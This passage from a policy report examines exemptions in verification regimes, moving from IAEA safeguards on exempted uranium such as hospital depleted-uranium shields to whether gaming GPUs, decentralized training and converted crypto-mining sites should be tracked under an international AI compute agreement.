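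The Protocol's wording can support either interpretation, and neither guide is legally binding. For uranium concentrate, the negotiators wrote a rule that adds smaller stores together into a national total. They wrote no such rule for material exempted by use, so an owner who divides a stock among several sites may be able to keep it out of the declaration.

### Selective access to exempted material

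Article 5 of the Protocol gives inspectors access to locations that a state identifies under Article 2.a.(vii), on the same terms as declared stores of uranium concentrate. The IAEA must give its reasons for the visit in writing and list the activities it plans. The state may send its own officials along, as long as they don't delay the inspectors.

These access rights are stronger than those for some other places. If a state says it cannot admit inspectors to a factory that makes nuclear equipment, the Protocol lets it try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The Protocol offers no such alternative for exempted material at a declared location. The state can still ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. A foundry might cover a casting machine, for instance, but it could not prevent the checks inspectors need to make sure the site contains no undeclared material or activities.

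Under Article 4, however, the IAEA may not check these declarations systematically. Part of the reason, given in the Protocol's preamble, is to keep the frequency and intensity of the IAEA's activities to the minimum that serves their purpose. Systematic checks would also undo the exemption, because if inspectors regularly drew up a balance of exempted stocks, the owners would be back under the system from which the IAEA had released them.

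Inspectors also make selective visits mainly to look for signs of undeclared material or work, rather than to check an inventory. At the university in Ruritania, the 35 grams of enriched uranium give them a right to enter the building and a description to compare with what they see. Because the state cannot be sure which location they will choose, even occasional visits make it riskier to hide something at any of them. But the IAEA cannot claim from such visits to have verified all of a country's exempted material.

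This provision also gives inspectors access only to locations the state has identified. It does not cover a hospital with a finished shield that the IAEA exempted because of its use, or a foundry whose stock is below the threshold. If inspectors suspected either place, they could ask to take environmental samples there, but if the state was unable to let them in, it could offer an adjacent location instead.

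### A depleted-uranium shield from purchase to disposal

Depleted uranium is left after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235. It is denser than lead, so a fairly thin layer blocks a lot of radiation. Hospitals use it as shielding in some cobalt-60 cancer treatment machines, and companies use it in containers that carry radioactive sources. According to the 2013 guide, such shielding is one of the most common nuclear materials in countries with hardly any nuclear industry.

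Suppose a hospital in one of these countries imports a treatment machine with 200 kg of depleted uranium in its shield. Depleted uranium is subject to safeguards regardless of its form, purity or quantity, so the country has to report the import. The label or accompanying documents should state the weight. The IAEA suggests that national authorities start looking for such shields in their registers of strong radioactive sources, since a hospital's cobalt-60 source may well be shielded with uranium. The authority can make the hospital's licence conditional on naming someone to keep account of the uranium and report any changes.

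If the uranium were only in the container that delivered the cobalt, and the container went straight back to its owner, the IAEA would regard the uranium as in transit and the receiving country would not report it.

The country can now ask the IAEA to exempt the shield on either of two grounds. If it cites the small quantity, the 200 kg counts towards a national cap, and the Additional Protocol requires the country to declare the hospital's address. If it cites the non-nuclear use, the model agreement sets no cap, and the Protocol requires no declaration because the shield is already in its end-use form. The second option is less work for the country and gives the IAEA less information. In either case, the national authority can record the exemption only after the IAEA has granted it.

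The hospital may then use the machine for many years. Because the shield is exempt, the state does most of the supervision during this time instead of the IAEA. The IAEA receives little or no routine information about the shield, but the national authority must continue to control it and track its location. The authority can inspect the hospital's records and, if national law allows, fine the hospital or suspend its licence for failing to report a loss.

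If the hospital sells the machine to a clinic in another country, the state must first bring the shield back under safeguards. Shipping containers are an exception if they return without changing owners, since a company that sends out sources every week would otherwise have to repeat the procedure each time. The 2016 guide also describes a company that avoids the problem by keeping its exempted containers in one accounting area and shipping only containers from a second area, where the uranium has never been exempt.

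The IAEA compares the exports one state reports with the imports another reports, and asks about shipments that do not match. It does not ask about transactions involving 30 kg or less of depleted uranium, though both states still have to report them. The IAEA would therefore send a letter about a mismatch over the hospital's 200 kg shield, but might not send one about a small container.

When the machine wears out, the country has to end the exemption before it transfers the shield to waste. The IAEA terminates safeguards on nuclear material in waste only after the material has been conditioned, or fixed in something like concrete, bitumen or glass, and only if it agrees that recovery is no longer practicable. An intact block of metal would not qualify, because the uranium is plainly recoverable. Until safeguards terminate, the uranium may go into retained waste, with reduced reporting.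 The hospital's shield therefore requires the most paperwork when it arrives and when it is scrapped, and very little in the decades between.

### The burden on holders and the value of the information

INFCIRC/153 limited the IAEA to requiring the minimum information it needed, and states with large nuclear industries had an interest in that limit. The IAEA justifies declarations of exempted material on the same grounds as declarations of concentrate, but it also tells states that fuller information should lead to fewer questions later. For example, a university that has already declared its 35 grams of enriched uranium is in a better position if an inspector's sample contains traces of it.

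Declaring exempted material adds little work for most holders. The national authority must already keep account of the material, so declaring a laboratory's few grams mostly means copying an entry from one record to another. A foundry can supply an estimate, and a hospital whose shield is exempted because of its use supplies no information for the Protocol. A company may worry more about the visits a declaration allows, particularly if it has a manufacturing process to protect, but the limits on access were written with that concern in mind.

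The information is most useful where the material is already in nuclear use, as at Tuwaitha, and the Protocol's strictest reporting duty applies there. The lack of any cap on exemption by use, combined with the end-use rule, is harder to defend. A country could cast 100 tonnes of depleted uranium into counterweights, five times the limit for exemption as a small quantity, and declare none of it under Article 2.a.(vii). The metal could still be recovered, although the country would also need a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make a weapon from it.

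## Graphics cards for gaming and rendering

Far more people own a graphics card than any other hardware that can train an AI model. Manufacturers sell gaming cards for home computers, and more expensive workstation cards with more memory for film studios, architects and engineers. Recent Nvidia cards of both kinds contain tensor cores, circuits for matrix arithmetic like those in Nvidia's AI accelerators, partly because games use small neural networks to sharpen the picture. An agreement that exempted all these cards would spare millions of owners who pose almost no risk, but it might also exempt someone with several thousand cards in a warehouse.

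### How many cards equal one H100

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and the link speeds are for one direction.

| Chip | Sold for | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest link to other chips | Chips per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 165 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 32 GB/s | 6.0 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 210 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 4.7 |
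| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | 364 | 48 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 32 GB/s | 2.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | 504 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 2.0 |
| H100 | Data centers | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 1.0 |
| B200 | Data centers | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.4 |

These figures support the usual estimate that six RTX 4090s are equivalent to one H100 (989 ÷ 165 ≈ 6.0). The draft treaty limit of 16 H100s would correspond to about 96 RTX 4090s, 75 RTX 5090s or 31 RTX PRO 6000s.

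The six-card figure depends on how the chip adds up its results. When a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Developers generally prefer 32 bits for training because rounding errors accumulate. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed with 32-bit totals, while its workstation and data-center chips do not slow down. With 16-bit totals, the RTX 4090 reaches 330 TFLOP/s, so three of them equal an H100. An agreement that used H100-equivalents would have to specify the size of the total, or owners could halve or double their declared holdings by choosing a different line of the data sheet. Nvidia also advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, which is 16 times the rate in the table, but that number is for 4-bit arithmetic and includes operations the chip skips.

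The ratio leaves out memory, links and electricity. Memory is the smallest problem, since six RTX 4090s have 144 GB between them and a combined memory bandwidth of about 6 TB/s, both well above a single H100. Communication is slower, because the H100 has NVLink, a direct connection between chips, while the RTX 4090 has only PCIe, the general-purpose slot that connects it to the rest of the computer. The 140 gigabytes of parameter changes in the earlier example would take about 0.3 seconds to cross NVLink at full speed and 4.4 seconds to cross the RTX 4090's slot. Six RTX 4090s can also draw 2,700 watts, against 700 for the H100, so anyone using gaming cards for a secret cluster would have to hide nearly four times as much power and heat for the same rated speed.

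*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much, however, so they are still good value, at least before the buyer pays for electricity, servers and engineers.

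### Gaming cards already doing AI work

Chinese firms have a particular reason to convert gaming cards, because US export rules keep the best data-center chips from them but are more lenient on gaming cards. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit consumer GPUs with larger memory chips or rebuild them in a shape that suits a server. An ordinary RTX 4090 is about three slots thick and its fans blow hot air around inside the case, so few fit in one machine. Resellers have also reportedly stockpiled such cards. There is no reliable public count of conversions, but IAPS concludes that Chinese firms are probably using gaming cards for small or medium-sized AI jobs.

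Most other conversions don't require a workshop. The American company Salad pays people for the use of their home computers and rents out the computing power at prices from $0.02 an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. If all of them were RTX 4090s, which certainly overstates their computing power, they would total about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In 2021 the same network was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so its use changed without anyone moving the cards. Two newer companies, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, are building similar marketplaces for small open models. The Render Network, which began by distributing 3D rendering across privately owned GPUs, also sells capacity for AI work.

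These marketplaces mainly sell inference, which means running an already trained model. Inference suits scattered cards much better than training does. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one RTX 4090. Each card can then answer a customer's question without exchanging data with other cards, so a thousand cards can serve a thousand customers.

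The distinction between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered nodes to produce attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the inference nodes used four times as much computing as the training nodes. A rule that excluded inference would have missed about 80% of the computing in that run.

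### Training one large model on scattered cards

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model across several sites. A large company can link its own data centers, or a community can pool its computers over the internet. Only the second, usually called decentralized training, could involve gaming cards in people's homes.

Slow home internet connections are the obstacle to training a large AI model across home computers. Epoch AI puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 updates. If home computers had to exchange every parameter change at 32 bits, one update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

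Developers have found ways to exchange much less data. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the participants combine their changes. In tests, training for up to 500 steps between exchanges caused only a small loss of quality. Participants can also send only the largest changes, or round the changes to a few bits. Developers can also split the model into consecutive stages, so that each card holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next card. Participants then don't each need room for the whole model, which matters a great deal to someone with a 24 GB card.

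The table compares three of the main runs. The figure for Covenant-72B uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Model | Training text | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s on 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B (reported March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
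| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mixed gaming, workstation and data-center cards |

The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone, but few people could have joined with hardware they had at home. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) say in *Covenant-72B* that each participant had at least eight B200 data-center chips, enough to hold a full copy of the model. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to report under a declaration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

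The run shows how far methods for saving bandwidth have come. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes that they had compressed by a factor of more than 146. They were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, on internet links no faster than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. The 94.5% measures time and doesn't show how fast the chips worked. In each 20-minute window, a participant with eight B200s processed about 11.8 million tokens:

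- 6 × 72 × 10^9 parameters × 11.8 × 10^6 tokens ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP
- 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That is roughly 24% of the chips' rated speed. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on common tests, scoring 67.1% against 65.6% on a widely used general knowledge exam. This is a respectable result for a model trained over the internet, although Llama 2 dates from 2023.

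Pluralis-8B came closer to training on home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run to which outsiders contributed 330 nodes, with at most about 60 connected at a time. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of these nodes, and the rest were workstation cards and the L40S, a data-center card. The system split the model into seven stages. At each boundary between stages, the uncompressed data for one 4,096-token text came to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The system compressed this data a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage diverged as they trained on different texts, so every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of their parameters.

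The nodes had a combined rated speed of 39,749 TFLOP/s, about 40 H100-equivalents. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of rated speed as a comparable run on a cluster of H100s. It reached about 24% of its hardware's rated speed, the same as the estimate above for Covenant-72B. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run's training error stayed slightly above that of a conventional reference run, which the company stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

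This is strong evidence that mixed hardware can train a model over the internet, but weaker evidence that gaming computers in people's homes can. Contributors needed at least 80 GB of ordinary memory, and the median node had 504 GB, far more than a gaming computer has, so many of the nodes were probably servers with gaming cards. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a node might need to send and receive about 113 megabits per second, nearly twice the typical upload speed given by Epoch AI. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the total rated speed, and kept four of its own nodes in each of the other five stages. If those nodes were equally fast, the company supplied more than half the computing.

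The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B training runs were small by the standards of leading developers. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest decentralized training runs at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. On that basis, a frontier run used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,300 times as much as Covenant-72B and 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

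At 24% of its rated speed, an RTX 4090 performs about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 100 days. Over that period, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 29,000 of these cards, and one of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would need 1.75 million. The 29,000 estimate is below the size of Salad's network, but it assumes that all the cards are RTX 4090s, run day and night, and work together as well in tens of thousands as they did in dozens. The last assumption is doubtful. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a centralized run to do equally well. Pluralis decided not to add machines to its slowest stage because more copies would have drifted further apart.

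Cards spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data when the model is larger, because doubling the width of each layer doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage. For reasons like this, Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, and doubts mainly that anyone could recruit enough hardware. The biggest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The computing used in decentralized projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

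### Homes, render farms and cloud gaming

The location of an RTX 4090 affects what its owner can do with it and how much trouble it would be to declare, even though its specifications are the same everywhere.

A home usually has one or two cards. Even a household with four RTX 5090s has less than one H100-equivalent. Households can now pool their cards fairly easily with PAIR, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2026 that passes parts of an AI task to idle computers on the same home network. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia PAIR utility joins every GPU in your home into a cluster* (2026) describes it as working with Nvidia gaming cards back to the RTX 20 series. PAIR sends separate jobs to separate machines, so it helps with inference but does not make them a training cluster. A register of homes would be enormous and would go out of date whenever somebody sold a card, and each entry would give inspectors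 almost no information.

A render farm is a business that computes the frames of films and animations, often on hundreds of GPUs in one building. A farm with 500 RTX 4090s has the equivalent of about 83 H100s. At 24% of their rated speed, these cards could perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, more than the Covenant-72B training run used. The farm also has cooling, staff and a local network. Even a 10-gigabit network is 50 times as fast as the minimum connection for Pluralis-8B.

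Declaring the farm would take little work by comparison. One studio would report 500 cards at one address, much as a state's declaration lists a ceramics firm's uranium, and it would already have the figures for its accounts and insurance. The studio could report the number of cards without revealing anything about an unreleased film, but it would have good reason to object if an inspector asked to see what the cards were rendering.

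Cloud-gaming companies run games on GPUs in their own data centers and send the picture to players as video. The GPUs may be gaming products, but the data centers have the power supply and fast networks that training needs. Demand also varies over the day. If players in one region use 5,000 GPUs in the evening and 1,000 before dawn, the operator has 4,000 available for other work every night. Baker and colleagues identified this kind of spare capacity as one route to undeclared work, and a declaration of the hardware would not show how the operator used it during those hours.

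Exempting "gaming cards" as a class would treat homes, render farms and cloud-gaming centers alike. A threshold based on the computing power at one site would separate them reasonably well. At 16 H100-equivalents, almost every home would fall below the limit, while the render farm and the cloud-gaming center would be above it. Companies like Salad don't fit either group, because each card is in a different house but one company can give work to all of them. They could report a total without listing anyone's address, as states do for smaller stores of uranium concentrate.

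### Arguments over exempting consumer cards

A practical reason to exempt these cards is that so many people own them. If 50 million households had to declare a card and 1% forgot, inspectors would have 500,000 undeclared cards to explain, nearly all of them held for innocent purposes. Finding another undeclared card would therefore be very weak evidence of a violation.

To correct those errors, officials would need to know who owned each card and might have to look inside private homes. Few governments would accept that to find hardware equivalent to a fraction of an H100. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that even a draft US bill on chip security explicitly excludes consumer hardware, and some treaty proposals also leave out most consumer GPUs. The small scale of Pluralis-8B also supports excluding them for now.

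The argument against an exemption is that a buyer could gather large numbers of cards and use them together. IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort might accumulate hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over the ten years to 2035, though better enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS thought this would be enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, quickly, but not to keep up with the frontier. The cards would probably provide no more than a fifth as much computing as China's own AI chips. These forecasts predate the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and IAPS considered its scenario with the largest purchases implausible. The comparison with Chinese chips suggests that a state with a chip industry would use gaming cards mainly to supplement its own chips or to avoid attention.

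Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to use a few large data centers as long as big training runs are legal. If an agreement banned those runs, a state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to spread the work out to avoid attention, even if that made training less efficient. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar tactic, in which a developer using rented computing divides a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. It compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

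A threshold for each site would apply to a warehouse of gaming cards, but inspectors would still have to find the warehouse. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to detect. A complete exemption for consumer cards would end tracking of those cards. Somebody could buy 10,000 RTX 5090s, more than 2,000 H100-equivalents, through ordinary shops and distributors, and no record under the treaty would show where they went. Requiring sellers to report bulk orders would restore some of the tracking without involving anyone who buys a single card. The rule would need to count orders from related buyers together, since a determined buyer could divide an order among many shops and names.

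The case for exemption will also weaken as the hardware improves. The RTX PRO 6000 already has more memory than the H100 and half its rated speed. IAPS saw signs that the gap between the graphics and AI markets was widening, since manufacturers earn more if AI companies cannot make do with cheap cards, but it warned that this could reverse. Smaller advances in training methods also weaken the case, because they reduce the computing a given model needs. According to Epoch AI, decentralized training already puts models below a certain size beyond the reach of regulation that relies on big data centers.

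Decentralized projects may be easier to supervise than their name suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the concern that peer-to-peer training has no single point of control from which it could be shut down. No outside contributor to Pluralis-8B held more than one stage of the model, and an inspector who seized one contributor's card would have learned little and hardly slowed the run. But Pluralis ran the one service that controlled which nodes could join, and it operated the first and last stages itself, so a government could have stopped the run by approaching the company. A group trying to evade a treaty would try to remove that dependence, but nobody has yet shown a large run that works without any such coordinator.

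### Limits on networking consumer cards

Instead of registering gaming cards, governments could require manufacturers to build them so that they cannot work together in large numbers. Kulp and colleagues proposed this at RAND in 2024 under the name "fixed set". A card would exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other cards fixed in advance. A studio could still connect eight cards in a workstation, but it could not join them to a thousand others to make a supercomputer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests enforcing a similar limit on AI accelerators through encrypted connections.

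Scher and Thiergart developed the idea for data centers. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection can carry the text a model produces, but not the parameter changes exchanged in training. A chip generating 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 32 kilobits per second. A node in Pluralis-8B might have needed 113 megabits per second, about 3,500 times as much.

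Better compression narrows that gap. In Covenant-72B, a machine with eight B200s uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second for about 70 seconds in every 21 minutes. That averages at most 6 megabits per second, or less than one per chip. A limit low enough to prevent such a run would still let a chip send text, but would interfere with services that produce images or video.

Gaming cards are also difficult to restrict because they have no separate network connection. All their data passes through the PCIe slot, including the scenery a game loads and the finished frames a video editor reads back. Uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames per second takes about 16 gigabits per second, which is 140 times the data rate that a Pluralis-8B node needed. A limit that allowed such video would therefore allow training traffic too. To block one and not the other, the card would have to recognise what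 the data was for, and software could disguise parameter changes as pictures.

The owner also has the card at home and can spend as long as they like tampering with it. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits could work with minor changes to existing technology, but they assume that inspectors have physical access and can monitor the site. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned more generally that existing technologies need hardening before anyone can rely on them against an adversary. It wanted controls on chips mainly for data-center hardware, with limited versions for consumer GPUs if these ever came under export controls. Workshops that can already rebuild a card with new memory are well placed to attack such a limit, and miners eventually defeated a simpler restriction that Nvidia put on some gaming cards.

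Ordinary owners would notice the limit more than a well-equipped evader would. A second-hand card might not work with its new owner's other cards until someone reset its list of partners, and a university could not combine old gaming machines into a small cluster without permission. The limit would not affect cards already in use. If manufacturers added it in 2028, a buyer could still collect unrestricted RTX 5090s for years, though their resale price would probably rise.

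*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an objection to the whole approach from the internet scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. This is a strong objection to any plan that has to account for every gaming card, but a weaker one to a rule that covers large sites and bulk purchases. Such a rule could miss many cards and still make a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP slow and expensive to organise.

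## Cryptocurrency-mining hardware

Cryptocurrency miners run some of the largest collections of computing hardware outside AI. Bitcoin miners use chips that cannot train a model, while Ethereum miners, until 2022, used graphics cards like the ones in gaming computers and render farms. An agreement that exempted hardware because it was "for mining" would treat both kinds of hardware alike. It would also leave out a Bitcoin mine's electricity supply, which is the part AI companies want.

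### Bitcoin machines and Ethereum cards

Both currencies began with proof of work, in which computers compete to add the next group of transactions to a shared ledger. They guess numbers and run each guess through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The first computer to find a result below a set target earns new coins. A computer's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

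Bitcoin's hash function needs little memory, so manufacturers can build it directly into an ASIC. Core Scientific, an American mining company, had about 151,400 Bitcoin machines running at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Together they computed 1.79 × 10^19 hashes a second. Hashing uses only whole-number and logical operations in a fixed order. The machines do no floating-point arithmetic, so they count as zero H100-equivalents. An agreement that limited "operations per second" without specifying the kind might count them as 17,900 H100s, because an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

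Ethereum's calculation also needed several gigabytes of fast memory, which removed most of an ASIC's advantage. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) found that miners mainly used GPUs, with a few ASICs from two manufacturers.

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which coin holders put up their coins as security for the right to add transactions. The change, known as the Merge, ended Ethereum mining on all cards that day. If owners had declared in May 2022 that their cards were held for mining Ethereum, every declaration would have been wrong four months later, even though the cards themselves had not changed.

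### How many cards the Merge released

Nobody counted the cards, but the difficulty of the guessing gives a good estimate of the network's total hash rate, which was 643 TH/s (trillion guesses a second) on 20 May 2021. McDonald estimated that the network's electricity use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022, and his formula can be reversed to calculate the hash rate from that figure. He allowed 20% for other components, cooling and grid losses, assumed that power supplies were 90% efficient, and estimated that by the Merge a typical card made 0.48 million guesses a second (MH/s) per watt.

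- 3.3 × 10^9 W × 0.9 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 2.48 × 10^9 W used by the cards themselves
- 2.48 × 10^9 W × 0.48 MH/s per watt ≈ 1.19 × 10^9 MH/s, or 1,190 TH/s

The median card drew 109 watts, which at the same efficiency gives 52 MH/s. Dividing the total by this rate gives about 23 million cards. The table compares this estimate with two extremes. In one, every card was an AMD RX 590, which *Green NFTs* (2022) chose as a representative mining card. In the other, every card was an RTX 3090, among the fastest available. The 16-bit rates come from the manufacturers' specifications, on the same basis as those for gaming cards above.

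| Assumed fleet | Hash rate per card | Cards | Dense 16-bit rate per card | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All RX 590 | 27 MH/s | 43 million | 7 TFLOP/s | 310,000 |
| Median card, mixed fleet | 52 MH/s | 23 million | 25 TFLOP/s | 580,000 |
| All RTX 3090 | 100 MH/s | 12 million | 71 TFLOP/s | 850,000 |

The middle row uses figures that McDonald took from a popular mining program in November 2021, when 55% of its users' cards were from Nvidia and 45% from AMD. It counts every Nvidia card as an RTX 3070 and every AMD card as an RX 580, two common models. This probably overstates the total, because many miners still had older Nvidia cards without tensor cores.

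The number of cards is uncertain by a factor of almost four, but the number of H100-equivalents is uncertain by a factor of less than three, because a fleet of slower mining cards would have needed more cards, each also slower at AI. Hut 8's purchases support the range. In 2021 it bought between 20,000 and 60,000 GPUs with a combined speed of 1,600 billion guesses a second, or 27 to 80 million guesses a second (MH/s) each. The estimate leaves out the few ASICs and any fall in mining between May and September 2022.

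### How much of the stock could train a model

On paper, the Merge released computing power equal to several hundred thousand H100s, but most of it was poorly suited to training. Both common cards in the middle row had 8 GB of memory. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest change and some running averages. An 8 GB card can therefore train a model of at most about 500 million parameters by itself, a twentieth the size of INTELLECT-1. Larger models would have to be split among many cards.

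The links between cards were slower than in a gaming computer. McDonald found that miners with about six cards per machine supplied most of the hash rate, and that people with a single card supplied only about 3%. Mining sends almost no data between cards, so builders commonly gave each card one PCIe lane instead of the usual 16. One lane carries at most about 1 GB/s on an RX 580 and about 2 GB/s on an RTX 3070 or 3090. At those speeds, the 140 gigabytes of parameter changes in the earlier example would take at least 140 seconds to transfer on an RX 580 and 70 seconds on an RTX 3070 or 3090, compared with 4.4 seconds on an RTX 4090 in a full slot.

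An owner could fix the links by moving the cards into proper servers, but could not easily add memory. The most useful cards were therefore the RTX 3090s, which have 24 GB, as much as the RTX 4090s in Pluralis-8B. There is no reliable count of RTX 3090s used for mining, but if they made up one card in twenty, they would have totalled about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is still a substantial amount to go untracked under an agreement.

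After the Merge, some miners switched to smaller currencies, but mining these did not bring in enough revenue to support so many cards, and many miners sold theirs to gamers. Others rented their cards out for different work, as Salad did with its network of home computers. Fortune (2025) reports that the mining company Hive Blockchain Technologies renamed itself Hive Digital Technologies in 2023 and planned to use some of its computers for AI. An inspector trying to trace the cards today would have to follow second-hand sales that nobody was required to report.

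### From Ethereum mining to an AI cloud

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI computing, began as an Ethereum miner. Three commodities traders turned a mining hobby into a business using Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2024). They formed the company in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation and renamed it in December 2019, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published for its stock market listing in March 2025.

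Mining still supplied $9.7 million, or 61%, of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). The rest came from other services, which the company was already selling when the Merge ended its mining. By 2024 its revenue was $1.9 billion, none of it from Ethereum.

| End of year | Data centers | GPUs | Active power | Power per GPU |
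|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 590 W |
| 2023 | 10 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,320 W |
| 2024 | 32 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

The last column, which divides the company's power by its number of GPUs, indicates that the hardware changed. The 2022 figure of 590 watts per GPU would not have been enough for a fleet of H100s, which each draw up to 700 watts and need more for their servers, network and cooling. Even if all 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 had been old mining cards, they would have made up less than 7% of the fleet two years later.

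CoreWeave therefore became an AI company mainly by buying new chips. Sales records for AI accelerators would have captured nearly all of this growth, whatever the company had declared about its mining cards. Its experience running GPUs was probably worth more to it than the cards.

### From Bitcoin mining to AI hosting

Core Scientific's Bitcoin machines could only mine, so it had no chips to convert to AI use. It did have large buildings with grid connections, which take years to obtain in some places. In February 2024 it agreed to supply CoreWeave with 16 megawatts at a site in Austin, Texas. In June 2024 it added a contract for 200 megawatts, which The Block describes as a 12-year deal that reuses some of the mining infrastructure. By early 2025, CoreWeave had taken up options that brought the total to about 590 megawatts.

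Under these contracts, Core Scientific provides the building, power and cooling, and CoreWeave brings its own GPUs. Core Scientific removes its old Bitcoin machines, whose number fell from about 171,100 to 151,400 during 2025, and plans to convert its whole portfolio within three years. It hopes to sell the machines, which can continue mining elsewhere.

Even the buildings need extensive work. According to Core Scientific, a conventional data center rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while AI racks draw 50 or more, increasingly above 100, which usually requires liquid cooling. In March 2026, the company had to correct earlier accounts that overstated the value of mining assets it had already decided to demolish. In the same announcement, it said about 350 megawatts of power were ready for CoreWeave, 21 months after the June 2024 contract, with the full 590 due by early 2027.

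At CoreWeave's 2024 average of 1,440 watts per GPU, 590 megawatts could run about 410,000 GPUs. A register of chips would have listed Core Scientific at zero H100-equivalents in 2023, and would still list it at zero after the conversion because CoreWeave owns the GPUs. Inspectors would need to know who owns the building as well as who owns the chips.

Other miners have made the same move. Fortune reports that AI companies wanted miners for their power and size, and that TeraWulf and Galaxy had made similar deals or plans. Core Scientific now lists six other mining companies that have signed AI customers for converted sites. CoreWeave agreed in July 2025 to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

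### Nvidia's limiter on mining

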